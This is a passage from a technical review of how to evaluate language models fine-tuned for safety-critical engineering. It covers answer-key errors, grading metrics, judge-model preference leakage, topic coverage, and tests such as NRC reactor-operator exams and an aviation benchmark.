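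The table also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both engineers missed, assuming that every question marked faulty really is faulty. Engineer B caught 5 of the 10 faults that A found, which suggests that B catches about half of all faults. B found 10 in total, so there are probably about 20. Together the engineers found 15, which leaves about 5 among the 85 questions that both approved. Biologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. The estimate also assumes that the engineers miss faults independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, more than 5 remain.

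Agreement doesn't establish that the reviewers are right, because both may rely on the same outdated manual.

Qiu and colleagues kept a question only if both of its reviewers considered it valid. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes questions on which qualified people read the rules differently. Qiu and colleagues note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in more than one way. A confident answer from a model might do the most harm on some of the discarded questions. A team could keep these questions in a separate set and check whether the model's answers indicate that the rule is open to interpretation.

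### What wrong keys do to a score of 98%

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that always gives the true answer scores 98%, while a fine-tuned model that has learned the same 20 errors from its training pairs and answers the other questions correctly scores 100%.

If a model scores 98% on 1,000 questions and 20 unidentified answer keys are wrong, its true accuracy can be anywhere from 96% to 100%. The model made no mistakes if all 20 answers marked wrong were in fact right. If the wrong keys are instead all among the 980 answers marked correct, the model made 40 mistakes and its true accuracy is 96%. In general, if a share k of the keys is wrong, the true accuracy can lie up to k above or below the score.

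For a fine-tuned model, the lower end is a serious possibility. If the generator misread a table when writing the training pairs, it may have misread it the same way when writing the test.

A common shortcut is to recheck only the questions on which the model was marked wrong. This can raise the score but never lower it, because nobody checks the questions where the model matched an incorrect answer in the key. Experts should also check a random sample of the whole answer key. If they find no errors in a sample of 300 answers, then by the rule of three the key's error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

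Questions also deserve a second look when many models choose the same answer and it differs from the key. In the test by Wang and colleagues, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same answer marked wrong on 6.8% of the multiple-choice questions, or about 2,200. Some of these answers are probably shared errors, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In other cases the key may be wrong, and only an expert can tell which. A few wrong keys hardly affect the result of the best model, which scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions, but they would matter much more for a model that scored 98%.

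Grading conventions also account for a larger share of the apparent errors among the highest-scoring models. In the study by Gull and colleagues, the automatic check marked 126 answers from the five best models as incorrect. Of these, 38 were within 0.2% of the right value but did not give the digits the question asked for.

Yuchi and colleagues were much more lenient, accepting any numerical answer within 15% of the key. That may suit textbook exercises with several rounding steps. For the invented pump with a minimum flow of 12%, it would allow answers from 10.2% to 13.8%. An operator who trusted the lower figure would run the pump below its limit, while one who trusted the higher figure would only be more cautious than necessary. A safety test can therefore set different tolerances for answers above and below the key.

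### Grading free-form answers

Grading answers by automatic text comparison was already a known problem in 2023. Acharya and colleagues pointed out that when a question asks for the symbol for helium, common measures give "H" half marks, although H is hydrogen. They had a specialist grade every answer from 1 (nonsense) to 5 (correct), without expecting any particular model to do better.

Averaging such grades can also rank a model with fewer correct answers above one with more. In the tests by Acharya and colleagues, Llama 2 got 27 of the 100 questions fully right and Flan-T5 only 13. Flan-T5 still had the higher average grade, 3.09 against 2.90, because many of its wrong answers were related to the question and earned 3 points each. The researchers therefore ranked the models by the number of correct answers.

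Qiu and colleagues compared automatic scores with expert grades. They gave 12 models 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions about the fire code. One open question describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door swings inwards. The right answer is that the door is not acceptable, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

The best models answered 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Architects and fire engineers graded five systems' answers to the open questions without knowing which system had written them. None of the four automatic measures, which included BLEU and BERTScore, correlated significantly with the experts' grades for accuracy. Three correlated moderately with the grades for clarity, between 0.34 and 0.38. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.6 on BERTScore and Claude Opus scored 85.0, while the experts gave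 them 57 and 66 for accuracy.

Inconsistency among the experts' grades would weaken any correlation with them, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team had already dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed widely. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from the answers and not from the graders, was about 0.54. Agreement was about as low for clarity, yet there the automatic measures did correlate with the experts' grades.

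The experts' average grades of 57 to 66 are not percentages of correct answers. The grading scheme gave 100 for a fully accurate answer, 90 for small inaccuracies, 80 for citing an irrelevant clause, 60 for leaving out critical information, 30 for invented content and 0 for a fundamental misunderstanding. An average of 60 could mean that every answer left out critical information, or that 60% of the answers were fully accurate and 40% showed a fundamental misunderstanding.

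Omissions matter a great deal in maintenance instructions. A mechanic removing a radio antenna from a Cessna 172 should first switch off the aircraft's master switch. The system built by Ha and colleagues retrieved the neighbouring page, which has only a diagram, and generated instructions that started with disconnecting the cable and did not mention the switch. Ha and colleagues evaluated the system's answers mainly by BERTScore, which averaged 0.87. In the Hong Kong study, answers that experts rated as poor scored nearly as high, so this average is weak evidence that the instructions are complete.

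A stricter method is to list the points an answer must contain and fail any answer that lacks one. Wang and colleagues tried this on answers from Qwen-Plus. Of 195 answers to engineering application questions that had scored at least 8 out of 10, 132 failed. Many of the omissions may be harmless, so for a safety test an expert should mark in advance the essential points, such as "master switch off".

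### Checking the judge model against experts

Experts can't grade tens of thousands of answers, so teams use a judge model and compare a sample of its grades with the experts' grades. Wang and colleagues had three experts score the same 50 answers without seeing the names of the models. The experts' scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen-Plus, the main judge, scored the answers 0.088 higher than the experts on average, and GPT-6-sol scored them 0.058 lower.

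Across all the answers, the two judges' scores differed by an average of 0.14, but the judges ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order. A judge can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but a poor basis for a pass mark. If a plant required an average score of 0.65, whether a model passed could depend on which judge was used.

Gull and colleagues had three experts label each step of 300 answers from five models. Their automatic check of the final result matched the experts' verdict on 93% of the answers. They had tuned the check on the same answers, so that figure may be too high. Experts later reviewed answers from other models and confirmed 160 of the check's 166 "correct" verdicts and 75 of its 86 "incorrect" verdicts.

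Flawed reasoning behind a correct result was much harder to detect. Automatic checks and a judge model together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked in answers with the correct result. The team also planted 60 misstated rules in such answers. The automatic checks found none of them, and each of four judge models labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

A wrong reason can be dangerous even when the answer is right. Suppose a model correctly says to stop the injection pump within three minutes, but explains that this keeps the storage tank from overflowing. An operator who sees the tank is nearly empty may conclude that the limit does not apply. A grader using an answer key that contains only "three minutes" would mark the answer correct.

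### Judges that favour related models

A judge model can also be biased towards the fine-tuned model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define preference leakage as a judge giving inflated scores to a student model because the judge is related to the generator, the model that produced the student's training data. The student has picked up the generator's wording and format, which the judge scores more highly.

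They distinguish three ways in which the generator and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues measured the effect for the closest relation, in which the judge is the same model that wrote the training answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two small models on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the fine-tuned models' answers in pairs, on two tests with 500 and 805 general questions.

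Take two generators, i and j. Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of i wins when j is the judge. The score for the pair is the average, over both students, of how far a student's result with its own generator as judge exceeds its mean result with the two judges:

½ · [(WR(i, i) − Mᵢ) / Mᵢ + (WR(j, j) − Mⱼ) / Mⱼ], where Mᵢ = ½ · [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] and Mⱼ = ½ · [WR(j, j) + WR(j, i)]

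If each judge lets its own student win 60% of the time and the other student 40%, both means are 50% and the preference leakage score is 20%. The averages over the two tests were:

| Generators, also used as judges | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

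The effect can be large, but it depends on the pair of models. All four high scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias against each other's students. The score measures only how the judges differ, not which is closer to the truth. Li and colleagues report that the bias grows as the relation becomes closer and as generated data makes up more of the training set, and that it is strongest for subjective questions.

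This bias should therefore affect engineering questions with a single number as the answer less than those that call for an explanation or a procedure, where grading depends more on the judge's taste. Suppose GPT-4o writes the training pairs about a pump and then judges the base model and the fine-tuned model. Only the fine-tuned model has learned GPT-4o's way of answering, so the bias would make fine-tuning look more useful than it is.

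Giving the judge a reference answer may reduce its bias towards its own or related models' answers. Wang and colleagues used Qwen-Plus both to write questions and to judge answers against a key. Qwen-Plus scored the answers of Qwen models only 0.001 higher than GPT-6-sol did. But those models had not trained on the generated pairs, so this was an easier test than judging models fine-tuned on them. GPT-6-sol may have favoured its own answers. The difference between its scores and Qwen-Plus's was 0.199 higher for those answers than for the answers of two other OpenAI models.

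The simplest precaution is to use a judge model from a different family than the generator. Experts should also grade a sample of answers from the base and fine-tuned models, mixed together with the model names removed. If the judge's scores show a much larger gain than the experts' grades, the team should not rely on the judge's figure.

### Finding the questions that nobody asked

An expert who reviews a list of 400 questions can correct all of them and still not notice that an important topic is missing, as seems to have happened in the Cessna test. Ha and colleagues list the manual's chapters, which include chapter 4 on airworthiness, chapter 39 on electrical panels and chapter 91 on wiring diagrams, but they instructed Claude to write questions on chapters 5–12, 20–37, 51–57 and 61–80. The reviewers checked whether the questions followed the instructions, so they could easily miss a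 gap in the instructions themselves.

Sorting the questions by type reveals some gaps. Wang and colleagues labelled every question with an industry and one of 21 task types. Only 483 of the 43,282 questions, about 1%, are on fault diagnosis, and only 21 of those concern metallurgy. Such counts reveal shortages only in categories that someone thought to include, so a lack of questions on hydrogen explosions would not show up unless someone had added that category.

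The list of topics should therefore come from outside the question set. Gull and colleagues drew theirs from accreditation criteria, professional examination specifications and standard textbooks before anyone wrote a template. They then chose 15 domains. For a plant, better sources are its hazard analysis, emergency procedures and reports of past incidents, because these are organised around what can go wrong.

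A coverage check could then go as follows. Before they see any questions, experts list the hazards and, for each one, the decisions on which staff might ask for advice. Two groups can do this separately. If many hazards appear on only one of the lists, both lists are probably incomplete. Next, two experts independently assign every training pair and test question to a hazard and settle their differences. An invented result might look like this:

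| Hazard | Training pairs | Test questions | Answered correctly | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump running below its minimum flow | 40 | 10 | 10 | Add questions in an operator's own words |
| Two pumps sharing one minimum-flow line | 0 | 6 | 2 | Write more test questions, and do not rely on the model for this hazard |
| Loss of electrical supply | 25 | 0 | – | Write test questions |
| Hydrogen in the containment building | 0 | 0 | – | Write test questions, or tell staff that the assistant does not cover this |

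The overall score in this example is 12 out of 16, or 75%, which does not reflect the model's accuracy on either of the hazards tested. The row for the shared line is the best indication of how the model handles dangerous questions outside the training material, but it is weak evidence because 2 correct answers out of 6 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The team needs more questions like these, written by people because generated questions tend to be easier.

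Once the team writes training pairs for the shared line, that row no longer shows how the model handles an untrained hazard. To keep measuring this, the team has to choose some hazards at the start and leave them out of the fine-tuning data. The team can give staff the approved procedures for those hazards directly, so nobody has to depend on the model's answer.

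## Licensing examinations and other tests written outside the project

A team that writes its own test decides what to ask and how strictly to mark, even if experts review every question. For a professional examination, someone outside the team has already written the questions and set the pass mark. In July 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a study that tested a fine-tuned model on examination papers written for trainee reactor operators.

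### The examination and the training questions

Until 2021, anyone who wanted to operate an American power reactor first had to pass the Generic Fundamentals Examination. Each paper had 50 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Twenty-two questions covered components such as pumps and valves, 14 covered reactor theory and 14 covered thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. There were separate papers for pressurised water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, and boiling water reactors, in which the water boils. Candidates who passed then took an examination about their own plant.

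Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, a publicly downloadable Google model that accepts text and images. They used every March exam from 2015 to 2021, seven for each reactor type. Three questions are missing from the public copies, which leaves 697.

The training questions came from the NRC's two public question banks, which have 2,140 questions for pressurised water reactors and 2,149 for boiling water reactors. The researchers removed 711 bank questions that matched a test question and lost one more to a software error, which left 3,577.

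The banks give only the letter of the correct option, so another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote an explanation for each question. It received the question, the correct answer and three passages from US Department of Energy training handbooks, then explained step by step why the answer was right and ended with a sentence naming the correct letter. Experts had written the questions and answers, so only the reasoning came from a model. But because Gemini was given each answer, it could have argued for it from a wrong principle, and Hwang and colleagues do not report that experts checked the explanations.

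They compared three versions of Gemma: the base model, a version fine-tuned on the questions and explanations, and a version whose training examples also contained retrieved handbook passages. They tested the first two without retrieval and with two kinds of retrieval, one that split the handbooks into 1,000-character pieces and one that split them at their headings. They tested the third only with the two kinds of retrieval, for a total of eight configurations.

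| Model | No retrieval | Fixed-size pieces | Pieces cut at headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.9%, 0 passes | 62.3%, 0 passes | 64.6%, 0 passes |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6%, 4 passes | 79.8%, 8 passes | 77.6%, 5 passes |
| Fine-tuned with passages | – | 77.5%, 5 passes | 75.5%, 4 passes |

The percentages are for all 697 questions, and the passes are out of 14 papers.

Fine-tuning raised the score by 13 to 24 points, depending on the retrieval setup. Retrieval added 10 to 13 points to the base model's score but only 2 to 4 to the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because the bank questions it was trained on already covered much of what the handbooks contain.

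The smaller differences are less certain, because Hwang and colleagues trained each version only once and differences of 2 points could easily come from the random choices in training. Pieces cut at headings worked better for the base model, while fixed-size pieces worked better after fine-tuning. Adding passages to the training examples lowered the score by about 2 points. The researchers suspect this happened because Gemini and Gemma received passages from different search methods, so Gemma learned to state facts that its own passages did not contain.

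### Papers passed or questions answered

The best configuration answered a slightly larger share of the questions about pressurised water reactors correctly, but it passed more of the papers on boiling water reactors. The number of correct answers on each paper explains why:

| Year | Pressurised water | Boiling water |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | **44** | 34 |
| 2016 | 37 | **42** |
| 2017 | 39 | 38 |
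| 2018 | 39 | **41** |
| 2019 | **40** | **41** |
| 2020 | 37 | **40** |
| 2021 | **44** | **40** |
| Total | 280 of 349 (80.2%) | 276 of 348 (79.3%) |
| Papers passed | 3 | 5 |

Bold marks a pass, which required 40 correct answers on each paper. Correct answers beyond 40 count towards the pooled accuracy but not towards a pass on another paper. On the pressurised water reactor papers, the model scored 44 on two and 39 on two others. On the boiling water reactor papers, it did badly on one and passed five by two answers or fewer.

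Hwang and colleagues prefer the number of papers passed because the regulator judges a candidate on a single sitting rather than an average over several years. That is a good reason to report it, but the count is unstable when a model scores close to the pass mark. One more correct answer on every paper would have given 10 passes, and one fewer would have given 5.

The number of papers passed also adds little information beyond the pooled accuracy. If every question were equally hard, a model with a true accuracy of 75% would pass a 50-question paper 26% of the time. At 80% it would pass 58% of the time, and at 85% it would pass 88% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would pass about 8 of these 14 papers on average, so the result is not evidence that the model has mastered the material in eight papers and lacks it in the other six.

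Pooled accuracy is better for comparing models because it uses every answer. Here its 95% confidence interval runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so the model's true accuracy could be above or below the pass mark. The true interval is probably wider, because the exam papers repeat some questions. For instance, one about measuring steam flow appears in both 2019 and 2021 with its options reordered.

The best configuration answered one question in five incorrectly. This error rate matters more to plant staff than the pass, because they will ask questions individually and a pass does not show which ten of the 50 questions the model got wrong.

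### Whether fine-tuning taught the model about reactors

The base model scored 51.9% overall, but its score differed greatly between text-only questions and questions with a figure, such as a piping diagram or a graph.

| Configuration | Text questions (561) | Figure questions (136) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no retrieval | 47.2% | 71.3% |
| Base, fixed-size pieces | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Base, pieces cut at headings | 62.9% | 71.3% |
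| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed-size pieces | 82.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, pieces cut at headings | 79.7% | 69.1% |

The model's 24-point higher score on questions with figures probably doesn't reflect greater knowledge of the reactor topics they cover. Figures are most common in questions about components, so the two groups differ somewhat in topic, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a gap.

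The low text score also looks odd beside the model's results elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports that this model scored 84.3% on the science test GPQA Diamond in its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. Hwang and colleagues do not say whether they used this mode.

Another possibility is that the base model often reached the correct answer but lost the mark because of how it worded the response. A program extracted the chosen letter from each response by searching first for a phrase such as "the correct answer is", then for the last option letter in brackets near the end. Every training explanation ended with that phrase, so fine-tuning taught the model to finish in the form that the program reads most reliably.

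The program found a letter in nearly all of the base model's responses, which counts against this explanation. But it could have taken a letter from a response that reached the length limit while the model was still comparing options. Retrieval raised the text score by 15 points without any training, which is further evidence that the model lacked knowledge, although adding passages to the prompt may also have changed how it answered.

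The uncertainty greatly affects the estimated benefit of fine-tuning. If the base model could have scored 71.3% on text questions too, the gain from fine-tuning without retrieval would be 4.3 points instead of 23.7.

The researchers could check this fairly easily. They could read a sample of the base model's wrong answers, or run it again in thinking mode with an instruction to end with the same sentence. They could also fine-tune a copy on explanations from an unrelated subject that end the same way. If that copy did nearly as well on the reactor papers, most of the gain would have little to do with reactors.

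Fine-tuning did not clearly help with figure questions. Without retrieval, the number of correct answers fell from 97 to 89. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 8 is unlikely to be chance only if at most 16 answers changed between right and wrong, and Hwang and colleagues do not report how many did. With fixed-size pieces, the score rose after fine-tuning. On a cautious reading, the large average gain came entirely from text questions.

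Two features of the set-up may have contributed. The researchers left the parts of the model that process images unchanged, although 652 training examples included a figure. The retrieved passages contained only text, so the model received no handbook diagrams. An assistant that reads piping diagrams would need a separate test of that skill.

### A gap in the training questions, or chance

The model's weakest result after fine-tuning was on the 2015 boiling-water paper, and Hwang and colleagues use it to introduce a way of finding gaps in what the training questions cover. For each paper, they compare the scores of the original and fine-tuned models with each model's own average for the reactor type. If a paper is hard, both models should fall below their averages by similar amounts. If the training questions barely cover its topics, the fine-tuned model should fall much further below its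 average than the original does, because it has gained less on that paper than on others.

On the 2020 pressurised-water exam, the base model scored 4.2 points below its average and the best configuration scored 6.2 points below its own. Hwang and colleagues conclude that this exam was hard. On the 2015 boiling-water exam, the base model scored 3.7 points below its average, while the fine-tuned model scored 10.7 points below without retrieval and 11.3 points below with retrieval of fixed-size pieces. They conclude that the bank lacks some of the material in this exam.

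The idea is attractive because it uses only scores that a team already has. It also addresses a real danger, since an assistant gives no sign that its training skipped a topic. But the evidence for a gap in this case is weak. It partly disappears when the two versions have the same kind of retrieval:

| Retrieval | Base model, points below average | Fine-tuned model, points below average |
|---|---|---|
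| None | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Fixed-size pieces | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Pieces cut at headings | 8.1 | 7.0 |

With pieces cut at headings, the base model was slightly further below its average than the fine-tuned one. The differences are also small, since the change from 3.7 to 10.7 points is between three and four answers on a 50-question paper. Larger differences occurred elsewhere without any obvious meaning. On the 2018 boiling-water paper, for example, the base model was 18.3 points above its average and the fine-tuned model only 1.3 points above.

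An exam paper with an unusual number of figure questions could produce the same pattern, because fine-tuning raised scores on text questions but not on figure questions. Hwang and colleagues do not report how many figures each exam paper contains.

A team can check for a coverage gap directly. Every question in the NRC's banks has a code for its topic and for the particular knowledge it tests. An engineer could label the questions on the 2015 paper the same way and count the training questions with each code. If the model failed mainly on topics with few training questions, the case for a gap would be much stronger. Comparing scores is most useful for deciding which paper to examine first.

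### Reworded questions left in the training data

Hwang and colleagues used a normalised exact match to keep test questions out of training, which accounts for the 711 removals. This left 124 test questions without an exact match in the banks.

They then checked the training data for close matches to those 124 questions. They scored the similarity of each pair of questions from 0 to 1 by comparing their three-character sequences, giving rare sequences more weight. For 62 test questions, the most similar training question scored above 0.90, and for another 31 it scored between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of the pairs were nearly identical, while others differed in substance. Without these 93 questions, the best configuration still had an accuracy of 79.8%, and it passed 9 papers instead of 8.

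The model answered 74 of the 93 correctly, or 79.6%, which is no better than its result on the rest. That would be reassuring if the training data contained no questions similar to the rest, but Hwang and colleagues did not check this. Of the remaining 604 questions, 573 had an exact match in the banks, and reworded or renumbered versions of these could still be in the training data. Only 31 of the 697 test questions passed both checks.

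The banks contain many such related questions. Question 8 of the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Generic Fundamentals Examination* (2019) concerns a controller that adjusts a valve to keep water flow close to a target, but the flow settles slightly off it. Examinees must say what happens to this remaining error, and to the range of flows over which the controller can adjust the valve, if the controller reacts less strongly. Both increase. The NRC's bank questions on controllers (2020) include the same question word for word, which exact matching would remove. A near-identical question comes just before it, in which the controller reacts more strongly and both quantities decrease. Unless that question also appeared on one of the 14 papers, it stayed in the training data.

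Other related questions differ only in their numbers. In the NRC (2020) bank for boiling water reactors, four questions require calculating the pressure at which a safety valve opens from the force of its spring and the diameter of its disk. The answer is always the force divided by the area of the disk. For a force of 1,200 pounds and a diameter of 3 inches, it is about 170 pounds per square inch.

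Exact matching may also miss a repeated question if its options are in a different order. A question about steam pressure and efficiency in the NRC (2020) bank reappears on the March 2021 exam with its four options rearranged. The researchers do not specify whether their program compared the options as well as the question, so it is unclear whether it caught this repeat.

Such overlap does not always help a model. The two controller questions are almost identical but have opposite answers, so a model that had merely memorised the training question would get the test question wrong. A model that answers both correctly has probably learned how such a controller behaves. That knowledge is useful, but the gain may still be shallow generalisation that extends only to new versions of familiar questions. This examination can't show whether it extends further, because the same organisation wrote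 the training and test questions, in the same format and largely from the same bank.

Researchers could use the topic codes to run a stricter test by holding out one whole topic at a time, such as controllers. They could also fine-tune on pairs generated from the handbooks instead of the bank, and use the examination only as a test.

### How human candidates do

About 13,000 people sat the examination after 1989. According to the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations for Reactor Operators*, their average score was about 91%, and about 96% of them passed. The best configuration scored 79.8%, close to the minimum passing score for human candidates and well below their average.

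The human scores also depended heavily on where a question came from. Each exam had 40 questions taken directly from the question bank, 5 significantly modified ones and 5 new ones.

| Origin of question | Questions per paper | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from the bank | 40 | 94–95% |
| Bank question with significant changes | 5 | Mid-to-high 80s |
| New | 5 | Low-to-mid 70s |

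The average candidate would have failed an exam made up entirely of new questions. New questions may have been harder, but candidates could also study the published question bank beforehand, so the pass mark applied to people who had probably seen many of the questions.

The comparison between the model and human candidates is unfair in both directions. Candidates could practise the exact bank questions that appeared on their papers, while the model could not. But the model was trained on questions similar to many of those on the test, and because the banks are public, the base model's training data may have included the bank questions.

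Hwang and colleagues do not break down the model's score by question origin, which would be more informative than the comparison with the pass mark. Their 124 unmatched questions cannot substitute for the new ones. They reason that 10 questions on each paper, or 140 in all, should have no exact match because they were new or modified. But the NRC's *General Information* describes the banks as collections of questions already used on past papers, and the published banks date from November 2020, so most questions that were new in 2015 were in the bank by then.

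Only the two 2021 papers are more recent than the banks. The best configuration answered 84 of their 99 questions correctly, so its score did not drop on the newest papers. But about four fifths of those questions also came from the bank, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

### What the examination leaves out

The examination covers general engineering principles. It has no questions on a plant's own regulations, its technical specifications (the conditions under which it may legally operate) or its emergency procedures. Those topics came later, in a written examination about the candidate's own plant and a practical operating test.

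One question in the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examination* (2021) resembles the pump examples in the earlier sections. It asks what happens if a centrifugal pump runs for a long time with its discharge valve shut and no recirculation flow. The pump overheats and may be damaged. A model could answer correctly, and so identify why a pump needs a minimum flow, but still give an operator the wrong minimum flow for a particular pump or the wrong number of minutes it can run before someone must stop it. The examination's instructions even tell candidates not to make assumptions based on a specific plant's procedures.

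Later examinations did test such details. In one site-specific question published by the NRC, a reactor is losing coolant, the crew has started the emergency procedure for this, and the containment building is at 150°F. The candidate must give the highest temperature that still indicates adequate core cooling. The answer is 44°F above the boiling point of water at the current pressure. One of the wrong options is 60°F above it, which is the plant's limit when conditions in the containment are harsh. A candidate cannot work out from general physics which limit applies, and an operator who confused the two could believe that an overheating core was safe.

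A high score on the fundamentals exams is therefore poor evidence that a model can answer the questions that matter most in an emergency. A low score would be more informative, because a model that misunderstands pumps and heat transfer is unlikely to apply a plant's procedures well. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend the model only as an aid to a licensed operator who keeps the authority to decide.

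### Aviation questions and an informal human score

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) is a public aviation test written outside any fine-tuning project, though it is not a licensing examination. Aviation practitioners wrote its 300 multiple-choice questions from ground-operations manuals, international standards and American regulations. About half concern work around parked aircraft. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the 44 models on the test's leaderboard in June 2026, at 82.7%.

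Brooker and Hughes compare this with an expert score of about 95%, which would leave a gap of 12 points. That score comes from a quiz at an exhibition stand, where a small group of volunteers answered some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. People who stop to take an aviation quiz may be unusually confident, and the questions they answered may have been easier than the rest. Brooker and Hughes call the figure informal and warn against treating it as a validated baseline. The NRC's figures come from thousands of candidates who sat complete papers under supervision.

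Errors in the answer key explain a small part of the gap. The researchers checked the questions that nearly every model got wrong and corrected two wrong answers in the key. They suspect a few more are wrong. Four other questions refer to figures that the models did not receive. Each question is worth a third of a percentage point, so a handful of faults would lower the best score by only 2 or 3 points.

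In one case, the models' shared mistake appears to be genuine. A manual requires ground staff to place a safety cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft and leaves the other cones to the airline or to industry guidance. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice but not what this manual requires. An assistant for a particular airport or plant could easily make the same kind of error, because a base model learns common practice from many sources and a local rule from few or none.

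Pre-Flight shows how well general models can do without fine-tuning on aviation documents, but not whether such training helps, because none of the leaderboard results measures it. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller relative of the model in the reactor study, scored 73.3%. The subjects differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result adds to the doubt about whether 47.2% on the text questions reflects the larger model's knowledge of reactors.

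A team that fine-tunes a model on aviation manuals could run Pre-Flight as a control test on both the base and the fine-tuned model. A gain would be more convincing than one on generated questions, because the team wrote neither the questions nor the answers. The team would still have to check its training data for the same manuals and regulations. The questions have been public since March 2025, so a recent base model may already have been trained on them. Brooker and Hughes are preparing a harder set that they intend to keep private.

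Even a large gain on Pre-Flight would leave safety-critical use untested, because Brooker and Hughes deliberately limit the test to business operations that are not safety-critical. Only 4 of its 300 questions describe complex situations on the ground.

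## Experiments on whether fine-tuning gains carry over to new material

In an experiment, researchers can control how the test material differs from the training material, which they can't do with an outside examination. They fine-tune a model, then test it on familiar material (new items from the datasets it trained on) and on shifted material, which differs in a known way. Comparing the two results shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning carries over.

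### Small models on Italian medical texts

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) adapted small models to five kinds of task on Italian medical texts, including marking the names of diseases and drugs, filling in patient forms and answering examination questions. They trained on 5,506 examples and kept six other datasets for testing only. Three of these were examinations, and three were collections of texts in which to mark medical terms.

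To give the original models a fair chance, the researchers put four worked examples in each prompt and used software that forced the output into a valid format. The adapted models had neither aid on the unseen datasets.

| Model | Familiar datasets, before and after | Unseen datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2, then 59.4 | 27.6, then 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3, then 59.0 | 24.1, then 35.9 |
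| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8, then 63.9 | 33.2, then 39.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, not adapted | 54.7 | 61.7 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. Gemma also received extra training on medical text before fine-tuning.

All three small models improved on the unseen datasets, but their gains were only about 10% to 30% as large as on the familiar ones. The adapted Qwen3 1.7B beat a model almost 20 times its size on familiar datasets but lost to it by 22 points on unseen ones.

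The two averages cover different mixes of task, so it is more informative to compare like with like. For Qwen3 1.7B, the results by task were:

| Task | Familiar, before and after | Unseen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marking medical terms | 20.4, then 62.6 | 24.6, then 44.6 |
| Examination questions without supporting text | 39.2, then 47.2 | 41.9, then 34.0 |

All of the gain on unseen material came from the task of marking terms. The score on the unseen examinations, the task closest to answering an engineer's questions, fell by 8 points.

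That fall may have more to do with the answer format than with medical knowledge. When the original model had the four examples but not the forced format, it averaged 34.5 on the unseen examinations, about the same as the fine-tuned model. Ferrazzi and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned model's score with the forced format, which would have settled the question. They also label this model as the version without instruction training in their detailed results, but as the version with it in their summary. Either way, fine-tuning brought no gain on the unseen examinations. The gain on the familiar one was 10 questions out of 125, which could be chance.

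### Steel frames and pass/fail answers

No published experiment appears to have done the same with questions generated from engineering documents. The closest engineering equivalent is a calculation task. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on written descriptions of steel building frames under a sideways load. The model had to predict which storey would deform most, and a numerical simulation supplied the correct answers.

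The training frames had three or four storeys, and the test frames had five or six. The researchers also trained copies of the model on the same descriptions with different answers. One copy learned to rank all the storeys, another to give the largest deformation as a number, and another to say whether the frame stayed within a limit. A control copy trained on rankings in random order.

| Training answers | Weakest storey found in taller frames | Same test, with two worked examples in the prompt |
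|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
| Full ranking | 86% | 74% |
| Largest deformation | 56% | 50% |
| Pass or fail | 15% | 32% |
| Random ranking | 24% | 37% |

Guessing would find the weakest storey 18% of the time. The worked examples matter because models trained on numbers or on pass/fail answers had no training in naming a storey. With the examples, the pass/fail model did about as well as the original model.

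Ranking therefore carried over well to taller frames, while pass/fail training gave the model no measurable knowledge of where a frame is weak. Yet on pass/fail questions about the taller frames, the pass/fail model beat the simplest baseline, which always gives the more common answer. A team that tested it only in that format would have seen a real gain. Training on an engineering dataset full of questions such as "Is this arrangement acceptable?" could likewise make a model better at giving verdicts without making it better at finding the fault.

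Li and colleagues also tried a larger shift. They gave heat-conduction problems to the model that had learned to rank storeys. These problems had the same underlying structure, with rows in place of storeys and cooling in place of braces. The model still produced well-formed rankings, which would have passed a format check, but it picked the right row no more often than chance.

These frames are simplified and two-dimensional, and a program wrote the descriptions from one template. The experiment also tests a method of calculation, whereas most questions generated from manuals ask for facts.

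### The dispute over memorisation

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of fine-tuning, called supervised fine-tuning, can generalise at all. It trains the model to reproduce supplied answers. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

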